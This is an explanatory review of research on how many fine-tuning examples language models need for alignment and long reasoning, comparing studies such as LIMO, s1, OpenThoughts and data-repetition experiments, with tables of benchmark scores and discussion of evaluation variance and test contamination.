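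Programming agents show a similar pattern on a measure that depends less on presentation. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the share of software problems a model solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as the training set grew from zero to 60,000 examples. The increase was roughly logarithmic and began to level off after 48,000 examples.

The point at which extra data stops helping may also depend on the model. *OS-Wizard* (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models to operate specialised scientific software. All three improved a lot with the first part of the data, but the model with 4 billion weights then largely levelled off while those with 9 and 27 billion kept improving.

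These four studies show that performance can keep rising well beyond 1,000 examples, but none tested exactly 1,000, so they don't show how much the first thousand contributed. Long reasoning traces are a separate case because the amount of data needed also depends on their quality and on the starting model.

### Does continued improvement refute the hypothesis?

The superficial alignment hypothesis could be true even if small datasets are not enough, because a model might have nearly all the knowledge it needs for a task and still require thousands of examples to use it reliably. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argues that the hypothesis must be false in that case, because Zhou and colleagues presented the success of small datasets as a consequence of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that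 critics have relied on undefined terms to read the hypothesis as predicting that accuracy stops improving after a few examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues' own results point to a large role for pretraining. Their fitted curves give the following accuracies on school mathematics:

| Base model | 100 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 62% |
| Llama-3-70B | 53% | 86% |

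Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on 100 examples does better than Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on 7,500. The two models are similar in size, so the difference probably comes mostly from pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a larger base model improved results much more than extra imitation data did. But within each row, adding examples also improves results a lot. This is strong evidence against the claim that accuracy stops improving after a small set of examples, but much weaker evidence against the claim that most of the ability comes from pretraining.

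Nathan Lambert takes a similar position in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025). Lambert thinks LIMA contains some important intuitions but left casual readers with the wrong lesson. A few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but those gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. Lambert makes the same criticism of LIMO's "less is more" message.

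Even so, Lambert believes that training after pretraining mostly works by "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". Models kept improving when trained on up to 14.3 million examples from OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset, which might suggest that fine-tuning was teaching them mathematics. Lambert replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can work much better than supervised training on millions.

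The comparison with reinforcement learning is suggestive, but the number of problems understates how much training the model receives, as the experiment with a single mathematics problem showed. Early gains are weak evidence of a latent ability, because people learning an entirely new skill often improve fastest at the start too. Lambert accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills and says that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. The advice to assume that the model has probably seen the skill in pretraining may be sensible for a developer choosing a training method, but it doesn't establish whether the model already had the ability.

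## For long reasoning, when do larger datasets win and when do smaller ones?

Researchers have reported small datasets beating large ones most often for long reasoning. In February 2025, GAIR-NLP reported that LIMO, trained on 817 examples, scored higher than the same Qwen model trained on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning traces. Yu and colleagues, who surveyed the field in October 2026, still describe fine-tuning for reasoning as less dependent on the quantity of data, with fewer than 1,000 examples often enough. But OpenThoughts' developers found that scores on many tests kept rising as the dataset grew to about a million examples. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the groups trained and scored their models.

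### A disputed baseline

In GAIR-NLP's test, LIMO scored 57.1% on AIME24 and the model trained on OpenThoughts scored 50.2%. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) later cited the 50.2% as evidence that a small, selected dataset can outperform a larger one.

Other groups got much better results from the same 114,000 examples. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists published scores of 66.0% for OpenThinker-32B, which OpenThoughts' developers trained on those examples, and 56.7% for LIMO. When Sun and colleagues ran both models, with eight attempts at each problem, OpenThinker averaged 64.2% and LIMO 53.8%.

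The three scores for LIMO are within about three points of each other, so the dispute is about the larger dataset's scores. Both groups started from the same Qwen model, so the gap of about 14 points between those scores must come from how they trained or tested the model, and LIMO's win depended on those choices. OpenThinker's 10-point lead isn't conclusive either, because AIME24 has only 30 problems.

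### Four levels of difficulty

To find out which problems extra traces help with, Sun and colleagues sorted the AIME24 problems by how often existing models solved them. They called four problems easy because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved them more than half the time without further training. Ten were medium because models fine-tuned on small sets, such as LIMO and s1.1, solved them more than half the time. Four were extremely hard because almost every model solved them less than 10% of the time, and the remaining twelve were hard.

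The team then fine-tuned the same Qwen model on sets of 50 to 20,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces for mathematics problems, using only traces with correct answers. The table also includes two models that OpenThoughts' developers trained on larger sets. The scores for 1,000 examples are averages over four training runs.

| Training examples | Easy (4) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | All 30 |
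|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 78.1% | 58.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 500 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 91.3% | 47.9% | 0.0% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
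| 20,000 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 100.0% | 95.0% | 47.9% | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 100.0% | 97.5% | 64.6% | 0.0% | 71.7% |

On medium problems, nearly all of the improvement came from the first 1,000 examples, and it hardly mattered which branch of mathematics they covered. The team made seven more sets of 1,000, each from a single branch, and the resulting models solved between 87.5% and 92.9% of medium problems. The model trained on calculus solved 91.6%, although the AIME requires no calculus. Models trained on short traces or on traces written by Gemini stayed below 90%.

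A thousand calculus solutions can't have taught the model much geometry or number theory, so this is good evidence that Qwen already had the mathematics these problems need. It seems to have gained a general way of working. However, the team defined medium problems as ones that LIMO and s1.1 could already solve, so a high score after 1,000 examples follows partly from the definition. The result is still some evidence, because models trained on entirely different examples did about as well, and the team found the same pattern on the 2025 contest.

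It is less clear whether Qwen could already sometimes solve the medium problems. It failed all eight attempts on half of them, but a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

### What more data adds on hard problems

Accuracy on hard problems rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples. Sun and colleagues conclude that it levels off at about 65%. None of their own models reached that score, which comes from OpenThinker2, a model that OpenThoughts' developers trained on a different collection. The gains clearly slow down, since the tenfold increase added 24 points and a further hundredfold increase added only about 12. But no model in the comparison was trained on more than a million examples, so 65% is only the highest score they saw from supervised fine-tuning.

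One reason hard problems need more data may be that their solutions have more steps that can go wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, solves a ten-step problem about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Sun and colleagues split one geometry problem into four steps and tested each separately. LIMO got each of the first three right at least 87.5% of the time, but the last only 25% of the time. Multiplying the four rates gives a 19% chance of solving the full problem, which LIMO did in one of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, which was trained much more extensively, got the last step right 87.5% of the time and solved the full problem in six of eight attempts. In another problem, the main obstacle was a long calculation of a tetrahedron's volume. LIMO got it right in none of eight attempts, s1.1 in two, and QwQ in all eight.

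Extra data mostly seems to make models more reliable. LIMO solved about 26 of the 30 problems at least once in eight attempts. OpenThinker2, with more than a thousand times as many examples, also solved 26, but its average score was 18 points higher. A few hundred good traces were therefore enough for the model to solve most of these problems occasionally, but solving them consistently took much more training.

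Larger datasets did not help with the four extremely hard problems. One of them asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that all its blue corners land where red ones were. DeepSeek-R1 kept dividing the problem into cases that made the calculation unmanageable, but it solved it when the researchers told it to divide by the arrangement of the blue corners. It could also count the arrangements with four blue corners when they asked about those alone. R1 could do the parts but chose a bad plan, and models trained on its traces may have learned the same habits.

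These problems were extremely hard for models from early 2025, though one that could run Python code solved them 25% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the zeros in the table don't show a limit on language models in general.

### Scaling to 1.2 million examples

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied larger datasets with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on where to get questions, how to filter them and which teacher to use. They then built OpenThoughts3, which has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science, all with traces generated by QwQ-32B. The table combines results from several parts of their study. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

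| Examples from OpenThoughts3 | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 70.8% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| 12,000 | 34.0% | 84.0% | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| 100,000 | 54.3% | 89.0% | 51.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

On AIME24, increasing the dataset from 12,000 to 100,000 examples added 20 points, and increasing it to 1.2 million added another 15. MATH500 scores barely changed after 100,000 examples, by which point the model was already solving most of the problems. Most of the gain in programming came after 100,000 examples. The first gain on GPQA Diamond may be partly due to format, because the score before it, 24.6%, is about what random guessing would get on four-option questions.

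The kind of data also matters. A 7-billion-weight model trained on the project's earlier collection of 114,000 examples scored 29.3% on AIME24, while a model trained on 12,000 examples from the new collection, less than a ninth as many, scored 34.0%. The new collection had different questions and a different teacher, and the training settings may have changed too, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. More examples still helped a great deal within the new collection, where a model trained on 100,000 scored 54.3%.

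### Does careful selection help?

The s1 paper reports that its thousand selected examples beat a random thousand by 13 points on AIME24. Sun and colleagues argue that careful selection makes a difference of only about one point.

Their evidence comes partly from a set of 1,000 traces for problems that closely resembled the medium and hard problems in AIME24. They used the test problems to choose this set, which should have given it an unfair advantage. The model trained on it scored 56.0%, compared with 55.7% for a set spread evenly across mathematics and 49.6% for a set of the least similar problems. In a related experiment, choosing training problems similar to the hard test problems raised accuracy on the hard problems by 5 points. Doubling the unselected set to 2,000 examples raised it by 7 or 10 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

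The s1 team did not select questions for similarity to the test, so s1.1, which combines their questions with traces by R1, is a closer check on their method. It averaged 56.3% in Sun and colleagues' evaluation, about the same as the evenly spread set. With R1 as the teacher, s1's choice of questions seems to have helped little.

This may not contradict the s1 team's result, because they used Gemini's traces. In Sun and colleagues' test, s1 solved 58.8% of medium problems and s1.1, which was trained on the same questions with different traces, solved 91.3%. The choice of questions may matter more when the traces are less useful. The teacher can matter as much as the selection did. When Guha and colleagues compared teachers on s1's questions, the model trained on Claude 3.7's traces scored 40.0% on AIME24, and the one trained on R1's traces scored 56.7%.

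The two groups also measured uncertainty differently. The s1 team's 95% interval, from 3.3 to 26.7 points in favour of the selected set, doesn't include chance differences between training runs. Sun and colleagues averaged eight attempts per problem and repeated their main comparisons with four training runs. Given the variation between those runs alone, choosing similar problems could have helped or hurt by about 4 points. Neither group's results rule out a moderate benefit from selection.

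Sun and colleagues describe their examples as random, but the 1,000-example sets in their detailed results contain the longest traces available. Length may be one of the most useful selection criteria. Guha and colleagues' best filter for mathematics kept the questions to which a language model gave the longest answers, and it beat random choice by 4 points on average. For programming, choosing the questions that a language model rated as hardest beat random choice by 6 points. In another experiment, they removed all traces longer than 8,192 tokens, and the average score fell from 51.4% to 42.3%, though this also left fewer examples.

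Selecting for length does not always work. In the s1 team's comparison, training on the thousand longest Gemini traces gave a lower AIME24 score than training on a random thousand. Still, Sun and colleagues' results don't establish how much their models gained from long traces, so they don't show that selection in general adds only a point.

The evidence for selecting a wide variety of problems is weaker. Sun and colleagues' single-branch sets scored between 51.0% and 58.6% overall, and the geometry set did better than the mixed one. Guha and colleagues averaged 41.3% with programming questions from the two best sources and 36.4% with questions from sixteen. Filtering the teacher's answers did not reliably help either, and for mathematics none of their filters beat choosing answers at random.

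### More passes over fewer traces

Small datasets have a clearer advantage when the amount of training is fixed. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared many passes through a few traces with fewer passes through many. They used three base models and traces covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the next larger one. The models trained on one trace at a time, so the number of updates equaled the number of traces times the number of passes.

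For example, Olmo3-7B scored 17.7% on AIME24 after one pass through 51,200 traces and 42.3% after 16 passes through 3,200 traces. Both runs used 51,200 updates, as did all runs in the table below. The average also includes GPQA, and the last column gives the share of tokens in the training traces that the model predicted correctly.

| Traces | Passes | AIME24 | AIME 2025 | Average of three tests | Training tokens predicted |
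|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.7% | 22.3% | 17.2% | 75.7% |
| 25,600 | 2 | 28.1% | 24.8% | 22.6% | 78.8% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 33.3% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 84.1% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 44.4% | 35.4% | 36.5% | 92.2% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 42.3% | 39.2% | 38.5% | 98.0% |
| 400 | 128 | – | – | 38.4% | 100.0% |

The two Qwen3 models also did much better with repetition. The team had chosen each model's learning rate to suit the single pass through 51,200 traces, so poor settings for the larger dataset are unlikely to explain the result. The benefit stopped growing around when the models had memorised their training traces. Further repetition harmed the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, whose average fell from 29.1% after 8 passes to 12.4% after 128.

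Much of the benefit of more passes came from learning to finish answers. Models were cut off after 30,000 tokens, and Olmo finished 24% of its answers after one pass and 89% after 32. In a separate count on GPQA, the model finished 244 of 792 answers after one pass and 781 of 792 after 16. Of the finished answers, 43% were correct after one pass and 41% after 16. This comparison may understate the improvement in reasoning, since the questions the one-pass model finished were probably easier. Making that model stop and answer, as budget forcing does, would show how much it had already worked out.

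Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already had. That would explain how 400 traces could work as well as several thousand, but repetition could also teach the model a new procedure.

Extra data can still help when the model has enough practice on each example and the teacher model is good enough. In another experiment, the team trained Olmo on mathematics traces by Qwen3-8B. With 16 passes over the data in each case, increasing the number of traces from 400 to 1,600 raised the average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. With traces by the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase only raised it from 20.6% to 20.8%.

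### Unequal training makes dataset sizes hard to compare

When researchers compare datasets of different sizes with a fixed batch size, they can't keep both the number of passes and the number of updates the same. Sun and colleagues used five passes for every dataset, in batches of 32, so the model got about 16 updates with 100 examples, about 156 with 1,000, and about 3,125 with 20,000. Models trained on the larger sets therefore got far more training as well as more examples.

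This may be why 100 examples left the model worse than before. Sixteen updates could be enough to disrupt its usual way of answering but too few to establish a new one. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, 32 passes through 200 traces generated by Qwen3-8B gave an average score of 24.5%, while one pass through 6,400 traces gave 10.6%. They used a different model and different tests, but their results suggest that Sun and colleagues found a minimum of 500 to 1,000 examples partly because the model trained so briefly on the smaller sets.

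Guha and colleagues chose training settings to suit each dataset's size. They used 13 passes through the data for their smallest sets, 7 for sets of around 1,000 to 3,000 examples, and 5 for larger ones. As the sets grew, they also increased the batch size from 32 to 512 and the learning rate eightfold. With these settings, a set of 1,000 examples gave about 73 updates and the full 1.2 million gave up to 11,700. This is a sensible way to test how well each dataset can work in practice, but it can't separate the effect of more examples from that of longer training.

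Kopiczko and colleagues had the opposite problem. They kept the number of updates fixed, so their largest dataset always got a single pass. They never tested 16 passes through all 51,200 traces, which would have taken 16 times as many updates. Their results are most useful to a developer with limited computing power. A developer who has enough for several passes through a large, good dataset may still do better with all of it. Developers often do make several passes. Kopiczko and colleagues note that DeepSeek used two or three for R1, and that the LIMO team used 15 on their small dataset.

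If LIMO made only a few passes through the OpenThoughts examples, that could explain its low baseline. The gap is 14 points, and changing the number of passes can produce larger ones.

The number of passes over the data may also explain an apparent conflict with O'Neill and colleagues, who found that new examples lowered the loss on held-out text more than repeated ones did. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, repetition raised the loss on held-out traces but improved accuracy, so a dataset can look worse by loss and better by accuracy. Stopping training too early can also give misleading results. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which performance on unfamiliar tasks first fell during fine-tuning and later recovered.

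### A theory of when to discard data

Dohmatob and colleagues studied when it helps to discard data in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input x is a long list of random numbers, and its correct label is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a flat boundary it falls:

y = sign(x · w)

The vector w sets the direction of the true boundary. A "generator" labels the training data using its own, possibly wrong, direction. A "pruner" then selects examples using a third direction, and a simple linear classifier learns from those. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the generator's direction and w, the generator mislabels a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the examples, which is zero at ρ = 1 and about 14% at ρ = 0.9.

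An example counts as harder the closer it is to the pruner's boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues analyzed the case where data is very plentiful, the pruner is almost perfect and the share of examples to keep is fixed. They proved that it is best to keep the hardest examples if the generator is also almost perfect, and the easiest if the generator is poor. Hard examples give the most information about where the boundary is, but they are also the ones a poor generator is most likely to mislabel.

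This theorem covers which examples to keep, but not how many. To study how many, the team calculated the classifier's error for strong and poor generators with small and large amounts of data. Keeping only a few hard examples gave the lowest error when the generator was strong and data was abundant. In the other three cases, keeping everything was best. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the team's settings for the strong generator are inconsistent. They put the pruner at one angle to the generator's direction and a different angle to the true direction, but for a perfect generator those directions are the same.

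The team also tested the idea on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using an image classifier both to label pictures and to choose which to keep. Keeping easy examples worked better when the classifier had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

Applying the theory to language models, they argue that a model like Qwen is a strong generator for most AIME problems, so a few hard examples are enough, but a weak generator for the hardest problems, where more data helps. This doesn't fit how s1 and LIMO were trained, because stronger models wrote most or all of the traces. If the generator is whatever wrote the training data, then s1's generator was Gemini, and nearly half of its traces in s1's dataset ended in a wrong answer.

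There is also little evidence that less data is better on average. The claim relies on comparing s1's 56.7% with 53.3% for the full pool of 59,000 examples, but s1 reached 56.7% with budget forcing, which was not used for the full pool. Without it, s1 scored 50.0%. The other large dataset in the comparison is the OpenThoughts baseline, which is listed at 50.2% but scored far higher in other tests. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the average score over all 30 problems rose by 11 points between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, so more data helped on average as well as on hard problems.

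The theory also leaves out the effect of repetition. Its classifier always finds the best fit to the examples it keeps, so it is never undertrained. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, too little training on each example was probably the main reason the larger datasets did worse.

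## Do the gains hold on other models and under stricter tests?

The s1 and LIMO results, and many of the later ones, come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested on a handful of mathematics tests. Smaller models and other model families often gain much less from similar training.

### Small models and long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten instruct models on solutions to the same 7,500 problems from MATH. They trained each model once on long chains of thought by QwQ-32B-Preview and once on short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

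| Student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% |

In both families, long traces worked better than the other training data for models with about 7 billion weights or more, and worse for smaller ones. The table only compares these two kinds of training data, so it doesn't show whether long traces left the small models worse than they were before training. The test conditions may also have lowered the scores for long traces. Each model had one attempt per problem and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, so a small model that kept writing without reaching an answer got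 no credit.

Size is not the only factor. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version specialised in mathematics, lost much less from long traces than the ordinary 1.5B model. Li and colleagues suspect that small models struggle partly because they know too little about the subject, which is close to LIMO's first condition. But the specialised model has also had more practice at solving problems, which may explain some of the difference. Small models can also benefit from long traces when these are mixed with short solutions. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, better than with either kind alone.

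Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, found the same pattern on MATH500. Short solutions were better for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and long ones were slightly better at 7 billion. To look for a reason, they examined the gradients, the changes to the weights that each example calls for. A gradient matrix can be broken down into separate directions of change with sizes σ₁, σ₂, and so on. The sum of these sizes measures how strong the change is. If pₖ is the share of the total in direction k, the effective rank measures how many directions the change is spread over:

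effective rank = exp(− Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

Four equal directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Long traces produced stronger gradients than short solutions at every model size, and the difference grew with model size. In one set of attention matrices in the 7B model, the total size of the gradients was 2.08 for short solutions and 3.36 for long traces, while their effective rank fell from 11.1 to 6.4. In the 1.5B model, the total size rose only from 1.60 to 1.68. Lan and colleagues take this to mean that larger students can turn a long trace into a strong, coherent update. With only three model sizes, the evidence is suggestive but doesn't show that the gradients explain the difference in learning.

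Their other experiment tests the fit between teacher and student more directly. They made teachers by averaging the weights of QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in different proportions. Both models come from the same base model, so the teachers differ mainly in how they reason. The 3-billion-weight Qwen and Llama students typically learned most from a blend of the two models.

*Ministral 3* (2026) reports a similar problem with one of Mistral AI's small models. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of short and long reasoning left the 3-billion-weight model brittle and wordy. It repeated itself a lot, and some answers never ended. The developers reduced these problems by training the model to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only the token in the example. The small model could evidently learn from reasoning traces, but it needed more guidance than the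 traces alone provided.

There is some evidence that small sets of traces work on newer models. Kopiczko and colleagues got good results on Olmo3-7B from 400 traces when they repeated them enough times in training, and repetition also helped two Qwen3 models. But Olmo, at least, is a weaker test of what ordinary text can teach, because its developers had already put reasoning traces into its mid-training data.

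### Why does Qwen gain more than Llama?

Fine-tuning on long traces beat fine-tuning on short solutions by 14 points for Qwen2.5-32B, but by only 4 for Llama-3.3-70B, which is more than twice as large. The contrast is clearer with very small training sets. In *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several base models on ten worked solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table gives the models' average scores over six mathematics tests.

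| Base model | Before training | After ten examples | Official instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 57.3% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3% | 50.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 11.2% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9% | 10.2% | 37.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that weaker models can't generalise from so few examples, while the strongest have little left to gain. The first claim is plausible, but a Qwen model wrote the examples, which probably made them easier for other Qwen models to imitate. The training may also have hardly changed DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose scores were identical before and after on four of the six tests. Qwen2.5-32B may have gained little for a similar reason. The team trained models above 7 billion weights with LoRA, apparently at the same low learning rate as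 in full fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, offer a more specific explanation for the difference between Qwen and Llama. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning on Countdown, the puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

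The researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' solutions: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Even before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, especially checking and backtracking. Backtracking was still rare in Llama-3.1-70B, so a larger model does not necessarily backtrack often.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that demonstrated them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Replacing the reasoning with placeholder tokens of the same length left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone did not help. Further pretraining on mathematical web pages rich in these habits also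 brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

This is good evidence that the habits matter for later learning, and it suggests why s1 and LIMO worked so well on a Qwen model. It also complicates the claim that fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining supplied, because Llama rarely checked its work or backtracked, and training on examples gave it habits that helped it learn later.

The result about wrong answers applies less directly to s1 and LIMO, which used no reinforcement learning. When Chandra and colleagues trained models on Countdown with supervised fine-tuning alone, the models trained on wrong solutions scored only about half as high as those trained on correct ones. Gandhi and colleagues' models could make up for bad examples because later reinforcement learning rewarded them for finding right answers.

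### One untrained model, several starting scores

Research groups measured different AIME24 scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before fine-tuning, ranging from four problems out of 30 to eight. The s1 team reported 26.7%, the LIMO team reported 16.5%, and the study that damaged parts of reasoning traces reported 16.7%. Other groups measured 13.3%, 14.6% and 23.3%.

The differences can distort comparisons between papers. Without budget forcing, s1 gained 23 points on AIME24, while the first version of LIMO gained 41. This overstates how much more effective LIMO's training was, because about 10 points of the difference come from its lower starting score. Its final score was only 7 points higher.

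Replacing one group's starting score with another's is an unreliable correction, because a prompt that helps the untrained model may help or hurt the trained one. Hariri and colleagues argue that a reasoning score measures the whole system that produced it, including the prompt, the method for choosing each token, the token limit, the stopping rule and the method for reading the answer. For example, a correct answer counts as wrong if the grading program can't read it, so fine-tuning may raise a score partly by making answers easier to read.

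It is therefore better to compare the models under the same conditions, as Sun and colleagues did. With eight attempts per problem, the untrained Qwen model scored 14.6%, LIMO 53.8% and s1.1 56.3%, so both fine-tuned models gained about 40 points. Even with the s1 team's much higher starting score, the gain is 23 points, so the choice of baseline affects the size of the improvement but can't account for all of it.

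### Repeated runs and a newer contest

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores change for reasons unrelated to training. They ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Scores on small tests such as AIME24 had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across runs. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, shifted average scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME24 score by as much as 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. A 7-billion-weight version of s1.1 scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another.

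They then retested many models under standard conditions, with ten runs on each AIME contest and three on the larger tests. The table shows the original 7-billion-weight Qwen model and three models made from it by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

| Model | Examples | AIME24 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None added | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% | 38.7% |
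| s1.1-7B | 1,000 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 80.8% | 48.2% |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 20.3% | 18.0% | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% | 55.6% |

Training on a thousand traces improved s1.1-7B on all four tests, including a contest held after Qwen2.5 came out. But it gained only about 7 points on AIME24, while the 32-billion-weight version, trained on the same traces, gained about 42 in Sun and colleagues' evaluation.

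Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared models by whether they solved a problem at least once in several attempts. On AIME24, s1.1-7B's lead over the untrained Qwen model grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten. For DeepScaleR, a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning, the lead over its starting model shrank from 9.0 points to 0.2. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made DeepScaleR more reliable at finding solutions that its starting model could already find. Fine-tuning on traces helped s1.1-7B solve some problems that the untrained Qwen model rarely or never solved in ten attempts. This is some evidence that the traces taught the Qwen model something new, though it might already have solved those problems occasionally if given many more attempts.

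### Had Qwen already seen the problems?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first part of each test problem to check whether they had been trained on it. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question exactly, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question. The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem from its first 60%.

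| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC23 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME24 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two Qwen models could not have guessed the exact wording of so many problems, so they must have trained on them or on close copies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH500 problems. It may have memorised those answers, or it may have recalled the full questions and then solved them. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3. They did not test the 32-billion-weight model used for s1 and LIMO, but it probably trained on much of the same text.

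In their second experiment, which used reinforcement learning, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen recall answers. The contrast between its results on MATH500 and the new problems supports this, but prior exposure may not be the only reason for the contrast, because long sums with decimal answers also require different skills from contest problems.

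These findings are most damaging to claims about latent reasoning that depend on Qwen's MATH500 scores. If a model has already seen the problems, a small intervention might bring out its memory of them instead of a general ability to solve problems like them. This could affect the large gain from ten examples on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the earlier result in which training on one problem doubled a smaller Qwen model's score. The s1 gain on MATH500 is also less certain than its small standard error suggests, because Qwen had probably seen many of the problems.

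The good results of LIMO and s1.1 on AIME 2025 are much less likely to reflect memorized problems, because the contest was too recent to be in Qwen2.5's training data. s1.1-7B also gained more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. If its improvement came from memorization, one would expect the larger gain on AIME 2024.

### Recovering from someone else's reasoning

A model can also solve a problem reliably under normal conditions but fail after a small disturbance. Li and Goyal tested this on 15 reasoning models in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (October 2025). They took a problem that a model could solve, kept the first part of its solution, and inserted a passage from the same model's reasoning about a different problem. The model then had to continue from there. To succeed, it had to ignore the irrelevant passage and return to the original problem.

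| Model | Average on five mathematics tests | Recovered after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| r1-distill (32B) | 72.3% | 69.8% |
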